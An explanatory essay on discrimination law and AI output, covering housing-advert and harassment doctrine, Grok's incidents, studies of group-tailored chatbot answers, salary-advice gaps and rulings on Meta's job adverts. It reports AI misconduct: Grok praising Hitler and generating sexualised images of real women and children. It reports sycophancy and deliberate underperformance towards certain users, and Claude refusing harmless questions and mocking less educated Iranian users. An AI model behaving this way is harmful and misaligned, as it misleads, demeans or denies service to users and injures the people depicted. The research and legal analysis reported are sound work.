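Discrimination law sometimes punishes the use of words or pictures even when no one has made a decision based on them. The US Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to make or publish a statement about the sale or rental of a home that indicates "any preference, limitation, or discrimination" based on race, sex, religion or another listed attribute. A claimant has to show that an ordinary reader would understand the statement that way, but doesn't have to prove that the landlord intended it or turned anyone away.

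This rule can apply to the choice of faces in a picture. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), Black readers looking for homes complained that the newspaper's property adverts had shown thousands of white people over 20 years and hardly any Black people, except in roles such as doorman. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because an ordinary reader might infer from the pictures whom the sellers wanted. Another appeals court rejected a similar claim against a Cincinnati newspaper the same year.

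A letting agent who illustrates every advert with generated pictures of tenants should therefore check who appears in them. If the agent uses a model that draws 96% of people as white, the adverts could resemble those in *Ragin*. A teacher who puts the same pictures on a worksheet breaks no housing law, because the worksheet doesn't advertise housing. For the same reason, most of what a general-purpose chatbot writes about ethnic groups falls outside the rule. A chatbot on the letting agent's website is different, since a renter could reasonably take its remarks about suitable tenants as the agent's.

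The leading European case on discriminatory statements is *Feryn* (2008). The director of a Belgian company that installed doors said publicly that he was looking for fitters but would not hire "immigrants", because customers didn't want them in their homes. No rejected applicant came forward, so a public equality body sued. The EU's Court of Justice held that the statement was itself direct discrimination, because it would strongly deter some people from applying. In 2020, the court applied similar reasoning to an Italian lawyer who had said on the radio that he would never hire gay people, although his firm was not recruiting at the time.

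In *Generative Discrimination*, Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024) derive three conditions from these cases. The statement must have a real link to an employer's recruitment policy, it must appear capable of decisively influencing who is hired, and it must be public. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that gay people should not be hired. The customer might reasonably assume that it tells others the same thing, which Hacker and colleagues think could make up for the chat being private. But nobody would normally take the remark as a description of whom the shop hires, so the other two conditions fail. They would be much easier to meet if the chatbot were part of the shop's recruitment website.

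### Harassment by a chatbot

Harassment law fits better because degrading words alone can be the harm. An American employee who sues for harassment under Title VII must show that she faced unwelcome conduct connected with a protected attribute, and that it was severe or pervasive enough to create a hostile working environment. She must also show grounds for holding the employer responsible. If the harasser is a colleague or a customer, she usually has to show that the employer knew or should have known about the conduct and failed to stop it.

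An office assistant built on a language model could meet this test if it repeatedly produced insults about Muslim staff and their manager ignored the complaints. One insult would rarely be enough. A person who receives the same insults from a chatbot at home has no employer to sue. The federal law on discrimination by businesses open to the public covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. It doesn't prohibit sex discrimination, and courts have generally not applied it to websites.

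EU law bans harassment in some services as well as at work. A claimant must show unwanted conduct related to a protected attribute, with the purpose or effect of violating a person's dignity and creating an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment, but does not have to prove intent. Hacker and colleagues argue that a chatbot open to the public is a service, so a sufficiently degrading answer can be harassment even in a private chat. They want courts to presume that a model that has produced an insulting answer for one user will do so for others, unless the company proves that the answer was highly unusual.

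In 2009, Germany's Federal Labour Court took a narrower view of what makes an environment hostile. It found that xenophobic graffiti on a workplace toilet wall, which the employer had not removed, did not create a hostile environment, partly because it covered such a small part of the workplace. Hacker and colleagues respond that a chatbot offers only conversation, so an insult there is not confined to a small part of the service.

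The argument works best for racist output. Its main example is a homophobic answer, but the EU directives protect gay people only at work, so a gay customer would have to rely on national law, such as Germany's. Women are covered by the EU directive on sex discrimination in goods and services, but it excludes "the content of media and advertising", and a company could argue that generated pictures are media content.

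Even on this generous reading, Hacker and colleagues do not think harassment law covers most stereotypes. A set of pictures in which every chief executive is a white man is rarely degrading enough. It isn't clearly direct or indirect discrimination either, because a claimant would struggle to prove a disadvantage that the law recognises.

A single user would also struggle to notice the pattern. About 34% of American judges are women. A model that drew women at exactly that rate would still produce three men in a row 29% of the time, and ten in a row 1.6% of the time. The developer is far better placed to detect the pattern by counting men and women across many images.

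### Grok's posts and pictures

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI operates on the social network X, posted public replies that praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI removed posts and apologised, blaming an update that for about 16 hours had made Grok echo extremist posts by X's users.

These posts were public, repeated and plainly degrading, so they avoid some of the difficulties of a private chat. But they were not about housing or xAI's hiring, so the statement cases do not apply. The most promising discrimination claim is under the EU's ban on ethnic harassment in services, if a court treats Jews as an ethnic group, as British courts do. The claimant would still have to persuade the court that replies on a social network formed part of a service's environment for her.

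Authorities turned to other laws. Poland's digital minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission after Grok had also insulted Polish politicians, and a Turkish court blocked posts that insulted President Erdoğan. In November 2025, Grok cast doubt on the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and prosecutors in Paris added this to an existing criminal investigation of X. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, whether or not anyone loses a job or is refused a service as a result. EU law also requires member states to criminalise public incitement to racial hatred, but only when it is intentional, and it is hard to attribute that intention to a company whose update went wrong.

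In the following weeks, X's users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some of children. X first restricted the feature to paying users and then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

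These victims were identifiable, and their injury was obvious. The UK's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to deal with child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop, under state laws that include rules on sexual deepfakes. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over images of herself, arguing that Grok was a defective product and a public nuisance. Under laws like these, a woman can complain about what someone did with her picture without showing that a man would have been treated better.

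Equality played a larger part in the investigation that the European Commission opened on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce certain risks to society, including gender-based violence and harm to the fundamental right to non-discrimination. The Commission specifically cited gender-based violence. A regulator enforces this duty to manage risk, but the duty does not make each image grounds for a discrimination claim.

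A woman could try to use the EU's ban on sexual harassment in services, since the images were unwanted and sexual. But if she doesn't use X, it would be hard to say that xAI harassed her while supplying her with a service. xAI could also invoke the exclusion for media content and blame the user who typed the request.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Americans who sue over a model's words may face two further obstacles. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It separately protects them when they remove objectionable material in good faith. In 2024, Xiang thought it unclear whether AI developers would qualify.

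The wording gives claimants a good argument, because a company loses this protection for material if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court refused to protect a website for requiring users to state their sex and sexual orientation and then matching them on that basis, but did protect it for what users wrote in an open comments box. Grok's users wrote the prompts, but the model composed the replies, so xAI looks more like a co-author than the host of a comments box. A developer would have a better defence if its model only repeated text that a user had supplied.

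A claimant who overcame a Section 230 defence would still need a law that the output broke, and the First Amendment limits what such a law can forbid. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a city's ban on symbols, such as burning crosses, that arouse anger on the basis of race, religion or sex. A ban on stereotypes milder than those symbols would be even harder to defend.

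American law can nevertheless regulate discriminatory words that are closely tied to unlawful conduct. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job adverts into columns for men and women, because the adverts proposed illegal hiring. The *R.A.V.* opinion accepted that a general law against discrimination at work can incidentally reach sexual insults. The existing rules on speech are thus easier to defend because they require a link to a home or a job, but this requirement also excludes most chatbot output from discrimination law.

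Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as speech. Eugene Volokh and other scholars argue that it does, because developers have a right to communicate through their models and users have a right to receive the output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. xAI has since challenged Colorado's AI law on free-speech grounds.

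### Should the law go further?

Xiang argues for further rules because stereotyped images could spread widely and users are poorly placed to correct them. If a large share of online pictures comes from models, stereotypes will reach people who never use one and may enter the training data of later models. A model trained largely on pictures in which 3% of judges are women may draw an even smaller share of judges as women. Users can ask for a different judge, but few will bother, and Xiang's own attempts brought in new stereotypes. She suggests requiring developers to assess their models for representational bias. The threat of bad publicity would then give them a reason to act, even if nobody could sue over a particular picture.

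Hacker and colleagues would go further and extend EU discrimination law to intangible harm. They draw on *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the US Supreme Court held that segregated schools were unequal even if their buildings and teachers were equally good, because separation gave Black children a feeling of inferiority. They stress that biased pictures are not comparable to segregation, and use the case only to show that courts can recognise intangible injury. The analogy is weaker than they suggest, because the schools in *Brown* turned away identifiable children on the basis of race, whereas an image generator serves everyone who asks.

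They also want developers to reduce bias in training and to test for it, and would make developers and deployers jointly liable when output breaks the law. But they accept that the law cannot punish every unbalanced picture, and they consider compulsory inclusive language largely unsuitable for a general law. As a compromise, they would require developers to let deployers choose how inclusive the output should be, above a minimum set by law.

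Somebody would have to set that minimum. For pictures of surgeons, it could follow the current workforce, the general population or an equal split between men and women, and each choice reflects a view about what pictures are for. Someone illustrating an article about sexism in surgery may want pictures that match the current workforce, while a careers adviser may want equal numbers of men and women. If the developer had to follow one official answer, both users could get worse pictures.

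Public debate offers some protection without such a rule. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that generative models make choices about representation unusually visible, so that many people can test and contest them. Users noticed the error in Gemini's pictures of soldiers at once, for example, and Google responded quickly. The lack of women in pictures of scientists is easier to overlook, because each picture is plausible by itself. This favours Xiang's proposal for compulsory testing over a rule about what models must draw. A duty to publish test results would leave the choice of pictures to developers and their users, though even that duty could face a First Amendment challenge in the United States.

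Supporters of stronger rules also have to consider who will enforce them. A government that can require AI models to portray society fairly could make developers include more women in images of surgeons, or punish them for doing so. The Trump administration already treats some attempts to diversify output as a defect in the models it buys.

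## Chatbots that change their answers to suit the user's group

A chatbot can give different people different answers to the same question, whereas a biased image generator gives everyone the same stereotyped pictures. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear rather than what is accurate or useful. Researchers have mostly studied cases where a user states an opinion and the model agrees. But if the conversation suggests that the user is a woman, a pensioner or a Republican, a model may shift its facts, opinions, tone or advice towards what it associates with that group, even if the user has stated no opinion.

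Adapting answers to the user's group is sometimes useful. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, give the example of extreme tiredness with nausea, which is not an emergency for most men but can be a sign of a heart attack in women. A chatbot that ignored the user's sex here could do harm.

A model may also perform worse for some groups, for instance because its training data contained little text written the way they write. Those errors have no consistent direction, whereas a sycophantic model's errors lean towards what the group supposedly believes or wants. Researchers can't distinguish the two by counting wrong answers alone.

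### Stated politics and swapped names

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published one of the first large tests of whether language models change their answers to suit the user. The questions covered politics, philosophy and research on language processing (Ranaldi and Pucci, *When Large Language Models contradict humans?*, 2023). The political set combined 17 topics from a quiz with 58 invented users, who introduced themselves and then asked for the model's opinion. Models tended to give the answer the user would prefer, and larger models did so more often. Perez and colleagues also reported "sandbagging", in which a model endorsed more misconceptions when the user seemed uneducated.

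*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a chatbot's replies vary with the user's first name, which it is more likely to know than the user's politics. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, define first-person fairness as fairness towards the person in the conversation, as opposed to people whom someone else is using the model to rank. They took opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations and generated replies to them under names associated with men or women and with four racial groups. A second language model then compared the replies.

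One user asked ChatGPT for 5 simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of teaching and engineering projects it suggested changed with the user's name. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some", the difference disappeared.

Across six models, the researchers found no significant difference in the quality of replies. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of replies to randomly chosen English prompts. The rate exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories, but the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in the final models than before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers.

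The overall rate is low partly because many prompts, such as sums, leave little room for a stereotype. The model that graded the replies agreed closely with human raters about gender but less closely about race. The method also doesn't cover anything after the first message, or any effect of how people write or what they ask about.

### Worse answers and different facts

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each question. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science exam questions that each of three models answered correctly in one experiment.

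| User's biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| American, little education | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, little education | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed with the user's biography. Llama 3 was less accurate with any biography than with none, and less accurate for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. This looks more like distraction by the added text than a response to the user's group. Claude's accuracy fell sharply only when the user was both less educated and Iranian. Education is not a protected attribute, so under discrimination law the relevant gap would be the 22 points between the less educated American and the less educated Iranian.

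Some of Claude's errors were refusals. Across the experiments, it refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. It refused to tell an Iranian with little schooling which radioactive process nuclear power plants use, but answered everyone else. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. They suggest that human raters who know little about a subject reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and that training may also discourage a model from answering people it might mislead. They acknowledge that their less educated users were caricatures, so the gaps may be smaller for real people.

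Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots and added one question to the end of each. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 then answered as if the same person had asked it. The answer should not have depended on who was asking, but in some subjects more than half the questions got significantly different answers for women and men, or for Black and white users. A significant difference here can be a small shift in the probability of a "yes".

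Some of the shifts followed political stereotypes. On factual questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent, both models gave the answer associated with liberals more often to women than to men. Older people more often got the answer associated with conservatives. Black users got more conservative answers than white users, which doesn't match Black Americans' usual politics, but most of the Black participants were from Africa. The models were also less likely to advise older people to see a doctor for the same symptoms. This doesn't flatter older users, so sycophancy doesn't explain all of the results.

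### Advice on what salary to ask for

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues had users state their sex, ethnicity or migrant status and ask what salary to request for a job in Denver. The models often suggested substantially lower salaries to women. Of 400 comparisons between groups across four models, 111 showed a significant difference. The researchers then combined the traits with the highest average suggestions into one persona, a "male Asian expatriate", and those with the lowest into another, a "female Hispanic refugee". The models suggested significantly higher salaries to the first persona in 35 of 40 tests.

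In another experiment, users gave an answer to an exam question and asked whether it was correct. Wherever the user's sex made a significant difference, the models confirmed women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong.

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested newer models with 80,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer. The candidates had identical qualifications, and only names and pronouns signalled their sex. All four models suggested higher salaries for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between.

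The models also ranked 25 other things a candidate might negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and share options, relocation help and severance pay higher for men. No prompt mentioned children or preferences. The researchers asked 500 Americans how strongly they associated each item with caregivers or breadwinners. The more people associated an item with caregivers, the more the models tended to favour it for women, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

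Born and colleagues suspect that the models give men and women the advice each group is likely to approve of, but their experiment can't distinguish this from stereotypes learned in training. The salary studies also don't all agree. Kearney and colleagues found that Llama 3 suggested slightly higher salaries for women, and none of the average gaps they found was much above $400.

### Names, writing style and memory

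Part of the disagreement comes from how the model gets information about who the user is. Weeber and colleagues collected over ten million responses from seven models, testing six ways of signalling the user's group across 24 combinations of task and attribute. When users stated their sex, race or age in the message, answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations. Real earlier conversations produced significant differences in nine, and a name in the developer's hidden instructions did so in only one.

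*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) found that the way a user's race was signalled affected models' answers more than the race itself. The answers changed in almost the same way for Black and white users identified by the same kind of signal (a correlation of 0.98), but less similarly for users of the same race identified by different kinds (0.66). In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals favoured Black users and others favoured white users. A claimant who gave a chatbot only her name therefore can't rely on an experiment in which users stated their race.

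Memory makes strong signals of a user's group more common. Many chatbots now store facts about a user and add them to later conversations, so someone who mentioned her politics in March may still get answers shaped by that information in June. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested six models with such stored facts. When the memory identified the user as a Republican, the first three sources in the answer shifted to the right. The shift was equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers, and it was significant for two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A memory identifying the user as a Democrat had a smaller effect, perhaps because the sources already leaned left. A memory identifying the user as a professor or an estate agent made no significant difference.

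A stored profile might also make a model more agreeable regardless of what the profile contains. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes loading a different person's profile as a control for this. If the model then agrees just as readily, the user's own group is not the cause.

### When groups should get different answers

Different answers for different groups are sometimes right, so developers can't simply train models to ignore the user's group. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that such a model would fail. It has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer treats groups differently in half of each set and alike in the other half. One question concerns a shop that forbids staff to wear anything on their heads. The shop may refuse a baseball cap, but US law can require it to accommodate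 a hijab.

The benchmark has two scores. Of the 1,000 questions where groups differ, let *A* be the number on which the model picks the right group, *B* the number on which it picks the wrong one, and *C* the number on which it answers that there is no difference. Of the other 1,000 questions, let *W* be the number on which it wrongly picks a group.

*difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)*

*contextual awareness = A / (A + W)*

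A model with *A* = 600 and *W* = 200 scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. A model that treats all groups identically answers every question in the second half correctly, but its difference awareness is zero because its *A* is zero. A model that always picks a group scores lower on contextual awareness because its *W* is 1,000.

Wang and colleagues found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks rewarded identical treatment. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular ones but rarely above 0.75 on the researchers' new measures. Telling models to be unbiased usually reduced their difference awareness, which is their ability to treat groups differently when the context calls for it. After that instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation could reply that neither sex was.

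Half of the eight sets depend on value judgements, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. People who want one rule for everyone would mark those answers differently, so the researchers let users of the benchmark choose which sets to apply. The questions also name the groups, so they don't test how a model acts on a guess about the user. But advice also includes questions where the user's group should change the answer, such as one about heart symptoms, and questions where it shouldn't, such as one about the salary for a particular job.

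### Two users ask what salary to request

Suppose Anna and Mark have the same qualifications and the same job offer. Each tells a chatbot only their first name and asks what salary to request. It suggests $140,000 to Anna and $150,000 to Mark.

The developer could argue that Anna and Mark received the same service, since both used the same model at the same price, and that nobody can say which figure is correct. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) stress in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* that such advice has no objective right answer, because the answer depends on how aggressively a person should negotiate. They add that women often face discrimination when they negotiate aggressively, so the developer could defend the lower figure as safer. But the chatbot didn't warn Anna of that risk or ask whether she wanted to take it.

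The developer might also say that women on average care more about flexible hours and less about pay. American employment law rejects that kind of reasoning. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a city department made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination, because what is true of women as a group may not be true of a particular woman.

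Anna, however, is using the chatbot as a customer, not an employee. The federal law on businesses open to the public does not cover sex discrimination. If the gap followed race, she could try suing under Section 1981, an 1866 law that guarantees equal rights to make contracts. She would have to prove that her race made the difference and that the discrimination was intentional. Swapping names could establish only that race made the difference.

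Some state laws go further, such as California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which requires all businesses to serve people equally, whatever their sex. In *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985), the state's Supreme Court applied it to car washes that charged women less on "Ladies' Day". Courts usually require intentional discrimination under this law. The car washes had openly chosen to set different prices, but a chatbot's developer would say that it had never chosen to give women lower figures.

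British law suits Anna better. The Equality Act 2010 covers services to the public even if they are free, and a provider can break it by giving someone a lower quality of service than it usually gives others. The provider's motive doesn't matter. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people of pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, swim free. The House of Lords held that this discriminated against a man of 61, even though the council only wanted to help pensioners. The Act also protects a man whom the provider mistakes for a woman. Anna would still have to persuade a court that a lower suggestion is a worse one.

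The EU directive on sex discrimination in goods and services covers services offered to the public but excludes employment matters. If a court treated salary advice as an employment matter, Anna could turn to the directive on sex equality at work, which covers access to vocational guidance. The developer would reply that she had access to the guidance and merely dislikes its content. The employment directives could matter more to a 60-year-old user who gets a low salary figure because of his age. EU law doesn't protect him from age discrimination as a customer, but the directive on age discrimination at work also covers access to vocational guidance.

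### Finding out and proving a loss

Anna has no reason to suspect anything, because $140,000 is a plausible figure and she can't see Mark's. If the product displays the model's written reasoning, she might find a clue there. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found that references to the user's nationality were 21.6 percentage points less common in models' final answers to programming questions than in their reasoning.

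Anna could also run her own paired test by asking again under a man's name, with the chatbot's memory switched off. If the answers varied as much as they did in the experiment by Born and colleagues, she would need about 50 answers under each name for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as clear as the clearest among the four models, and about 800 for the faintest. She would have to test the same version that advised her, because differences between versions can be larger than the gap she is looking for. Geiger and colleagues found significant gender gaps in all four versions of ChatGPT they tested, but larger gaps between the versions.

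In Britain and the EU, a claimant who presents facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the defendant. A careful test of the chatbot might be enough to do this. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that the employer's refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer. In the United States, Anna would have to describe a plausible case before a court ordered the developer to hand over its records.

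Suppose she asks for $140,000 and gets it. She may have lost less than $10,000, depending on what the employer would have paid. If the employer would have gone no higher than $143,000, she has lost $3,000 a year, and if the salary was fixed, she has lost nothing. She must also show that she would have followed the higher suggestion. The study of negotiation advice doesn't help with this, because it measured what the models recommended, not what people did next.

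Some laws compensate people who can't prove a financial loss. British courts can award damages for injured feelings, and California's Unruh Act sets minimum damages of $4,000 for a violation.

If the same employer hired Mark and paid him more for equal work, Anna might do better to sue the employer. In 2023, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled for a woman whose employer had paid a male colleague €1,000 a month more for several months, and rejected the employer's defence that he had negotiated better. American courts have split on whether to accept that defence.

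### A pleased but misinformed user

Suppose Anna asks a chatbot to check her answer to an exam question, and she is pleased when it tells her that her wrong answer is right. The results of Sorokovikova and colleagues suggest that the chatbot would more often tell a man with the same answer that he was wrong. A Republican whose assistant cites more conservative sources may also be pleased, and may therefore trust it more.

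Consumer protection law has an advantage here because it doesn't require comparing one group with another. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. EU and British law have similar rules. A developer that advertised impartial answers would be at risk if it knew that its model adjusted facts to the user's apparent politics. A developer that made no such promise and warned users that the chatbot makes mistakes would have a better defence.

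These rules work best for false statements of fact. No answer is widely accepted as correct on abortion or Catalan independence, so *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) treats anything from 4 to 6 on a scale of 0 to 10 as neutral. A regulator could hardly call an answer of 7 deceptive. There may also be no untailored answer to compare with the tailored one. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that models tailor their answers to the kind of person they infer is asking, even when given only a survey question.

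Product liability fits a narrower set of cases. The EU's new directive counts software as a product and covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An older man who became seriously ill after a chatbot advised him not to see a doctor might have a claim. Anna would not, because the directive's introductory text says that purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

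Even the sick man would face a dispute over whether bad advice is a defective product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The Court of Justice held, under the older directive, that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer has more control than a newspaper publisher does over how its product treats different readers. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed product claims about the design of a chatbot app, but not about the ideas it expressed. A lawyer could try to argue that using a person's apparent age or sex is a design flaw.

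Neither body of law deals well with advice that is reasonable in itself but that a model gives mainly to one sex. If a chatbot recommends that Anna negotiate parental leave, it hasn't lied to her or physically injured her, and she may even like the idea.

Equality law can still count this as worse treatment. In *Gill v El Vino* (1983), a London wine bar refused to serve women standing at the bar and offered them table service in a back room. Some customers might have preferred a table, but the Court of Appeal held that the bar had treated women less favourably because they could not choose to drink where the men did. In *Birmingham City Council v EOC* (1989), the city had fewer places for girls than for boys at its selective schools. The House of Lords held that it was enough that the girls had lost a choice they reasonably valued, and that they did not have to prove selective schools were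 better. The US Supreme Court recognised a similar injury in *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), saying that discrimination can do serious harm by perpetuating "archaic and stereotypic notions", even where no money is at stake.

These cases only partly help Anna, because the wine bar and the city took a choice away, while a chatbot changes which choices come first, and she can still ask about share options herself. She would have to argue that people who seek advice often don't know what to ask for. The Republican's case is even weaker, because political opinion is not a protected attribute in US federal law on services or in the EU's equality directives. A few places, such as Washington, D.C., do protect political affiliation.

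Developers could avoid much of the problem by having the model ask instead of guess. Wang and colleagues mention Google Translate, which offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify the doctor's sex. A chatbot could give Anna and Mark the same salary range and ask each whether parental leave matters.

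## Meta's job adverts and Europe's rules for general-purpose models

A woman who never sees an advert for a mechanic's job has even less to base a complaint on than Anna, because she doesn't know the job exists. Even so, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found in 2025 that Facebook's owner, Meta, discriminated by sex in choosing which users saw job adverts. Their rulings concern an advertising algorithm, not a general-purpose model, but they show that discrimination law can apply to software that hasn't rejected anyone.

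### How campaigners tested the adverts

An advertiser on Facebook specifies who may see an advert, but its budget rarely covers everyone who qualifies, so Facebook's software chooses among them, partly by predicting who will click. To test how the software chooses, the British campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook in 2021 to run real job adverts in the UK without targeting either sex. It later ran similar tests in other countries. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı that the campaigners took vacancies from the job site Indeed, used neutral wording and pictures, and checked about a week later who had seen the adverts (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026).

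The table combines the 2021 results with later ones that Ekklesia, a British think tank, republished in 2023.

| Job advertised | Where | Who saw the advert |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | UK | 96% men |
| Nursery nurse | UK | 95% women |
| Pilot | UK | 75% men |
| Psychologist | UK | 77% women |
| Receptionist | Netherlands | 97% women |
| Chef | Netherlands | 79% men |
| Psychologist | France | 12% men |
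| Pilot | France | about 25% women |
| Mechanic | Six countries together | 90.9% men |
| Preschool teacher | Six countries together | 78.6% women |

If equal numbers of men and women could have seen the British mechanic advert, a woman was one twenty-fourth as likely as a man to see it. That ratio, about 0.04, is far below the American four-fifths (0.8) threshold.

Meta could reply that fewer women are qualified mechanics, or want to be. Researchers in the United States dealt with part of this objection by advertising similar jobs at companies whose staff were mostly men or mostly women. The Intercept (2021) reported that Facebook showed the adverts for mostly male companies to more men and those for mostly female companies to more women, although the jobs required the same qualifications.

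Advert prices can also affect who sees a job advert. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) studied an advert for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach men and women equally. Fewer women saw it because other advertisers pay more to reach young women, so software that looked for the cheapest views showed it to more men. Removing stereotypes from the click predictions would not have solved that problem. The size of the gap also depends on the platform. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* found that women's share of the audience on Google differed by no more than 20 percentage points between adverts, and that in Germany the advert shown most to women was for truck drivers. But the two platforms charged for adverts differently, so the results are not directly comparable.

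### The Dutch and French rulings

In June 2023, Global Witness and women's groups took their results to the equality bodies in both countries. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 (Opinion 2025-17) that Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated against Dutch users on the basis of sex.

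According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the institute held that showing job adverts to users is a service under Dutch equal treatment law. The institute found that the test results created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found, and that Meta had not shown that it did so.

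Meta told the institute that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. According to Bannor, Meta also acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm uses data such as age, interests, location and sex. The campaigners' results also differed by age, but the institute did not find age discrimination. The campaigners could not test for race because Facebook tells advertisers the age and sex of the people who saw an advert, but not their ethnic origin.

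France's Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make their job adverts non-discriminatory and gave them three months to report what they had done. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options.

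Both bodies called the discrimination indirect, which gave Meta a chance to justify it. The French decision could have supported a finding of direct discrimination, for which EU law allows very few defences. In the translation in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", which is close to the definition of direct discrimination. If the algorithm uses a woman's sex to predict that she won't click on an advert for a mechanic's job, a claimant could argue that her sex is the reason she doesn't see it. Meta would answer that sex is one signal among many and that the algorithm may show the advert to women whose other data suggest an interest.

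Neither ruling is binding. The Dutch institute cannot impose fines or award compensation, although a Dutch court would normally take its opinion into account. The Défenseur des droits can publish a special report if a company ignores its recommendations. By December 2026, Meta had not announced any change to its European system in response to either ruling.

### The American settlement

Meta did change its system in the United States, where the government sued it. On 21 June 2022, the Justice Department alleged that Facebook's delivery of housing adverts discriminated by race, sex, disability and other attributes in the Fair Housing Act. According to the department's summary of the case, Meta settled and a court approved the agreement six days later, so no judge decided whether the algorithm was unlawful.

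Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Act but trivial for a company of its size. More importantly, under the other terms it stopped offering housing advertisers a tool for finding people similar to their existing customers, and built the Variance Reduction System. While an advert is running, this system compares the people who have seen it with everyone who was eligible to see it. If women are half the eligible users but only 35% of the views so far, the system adjusts its bids so that more women see the advert. It does the same for race, which Meta estimates from surnames and postcodes.

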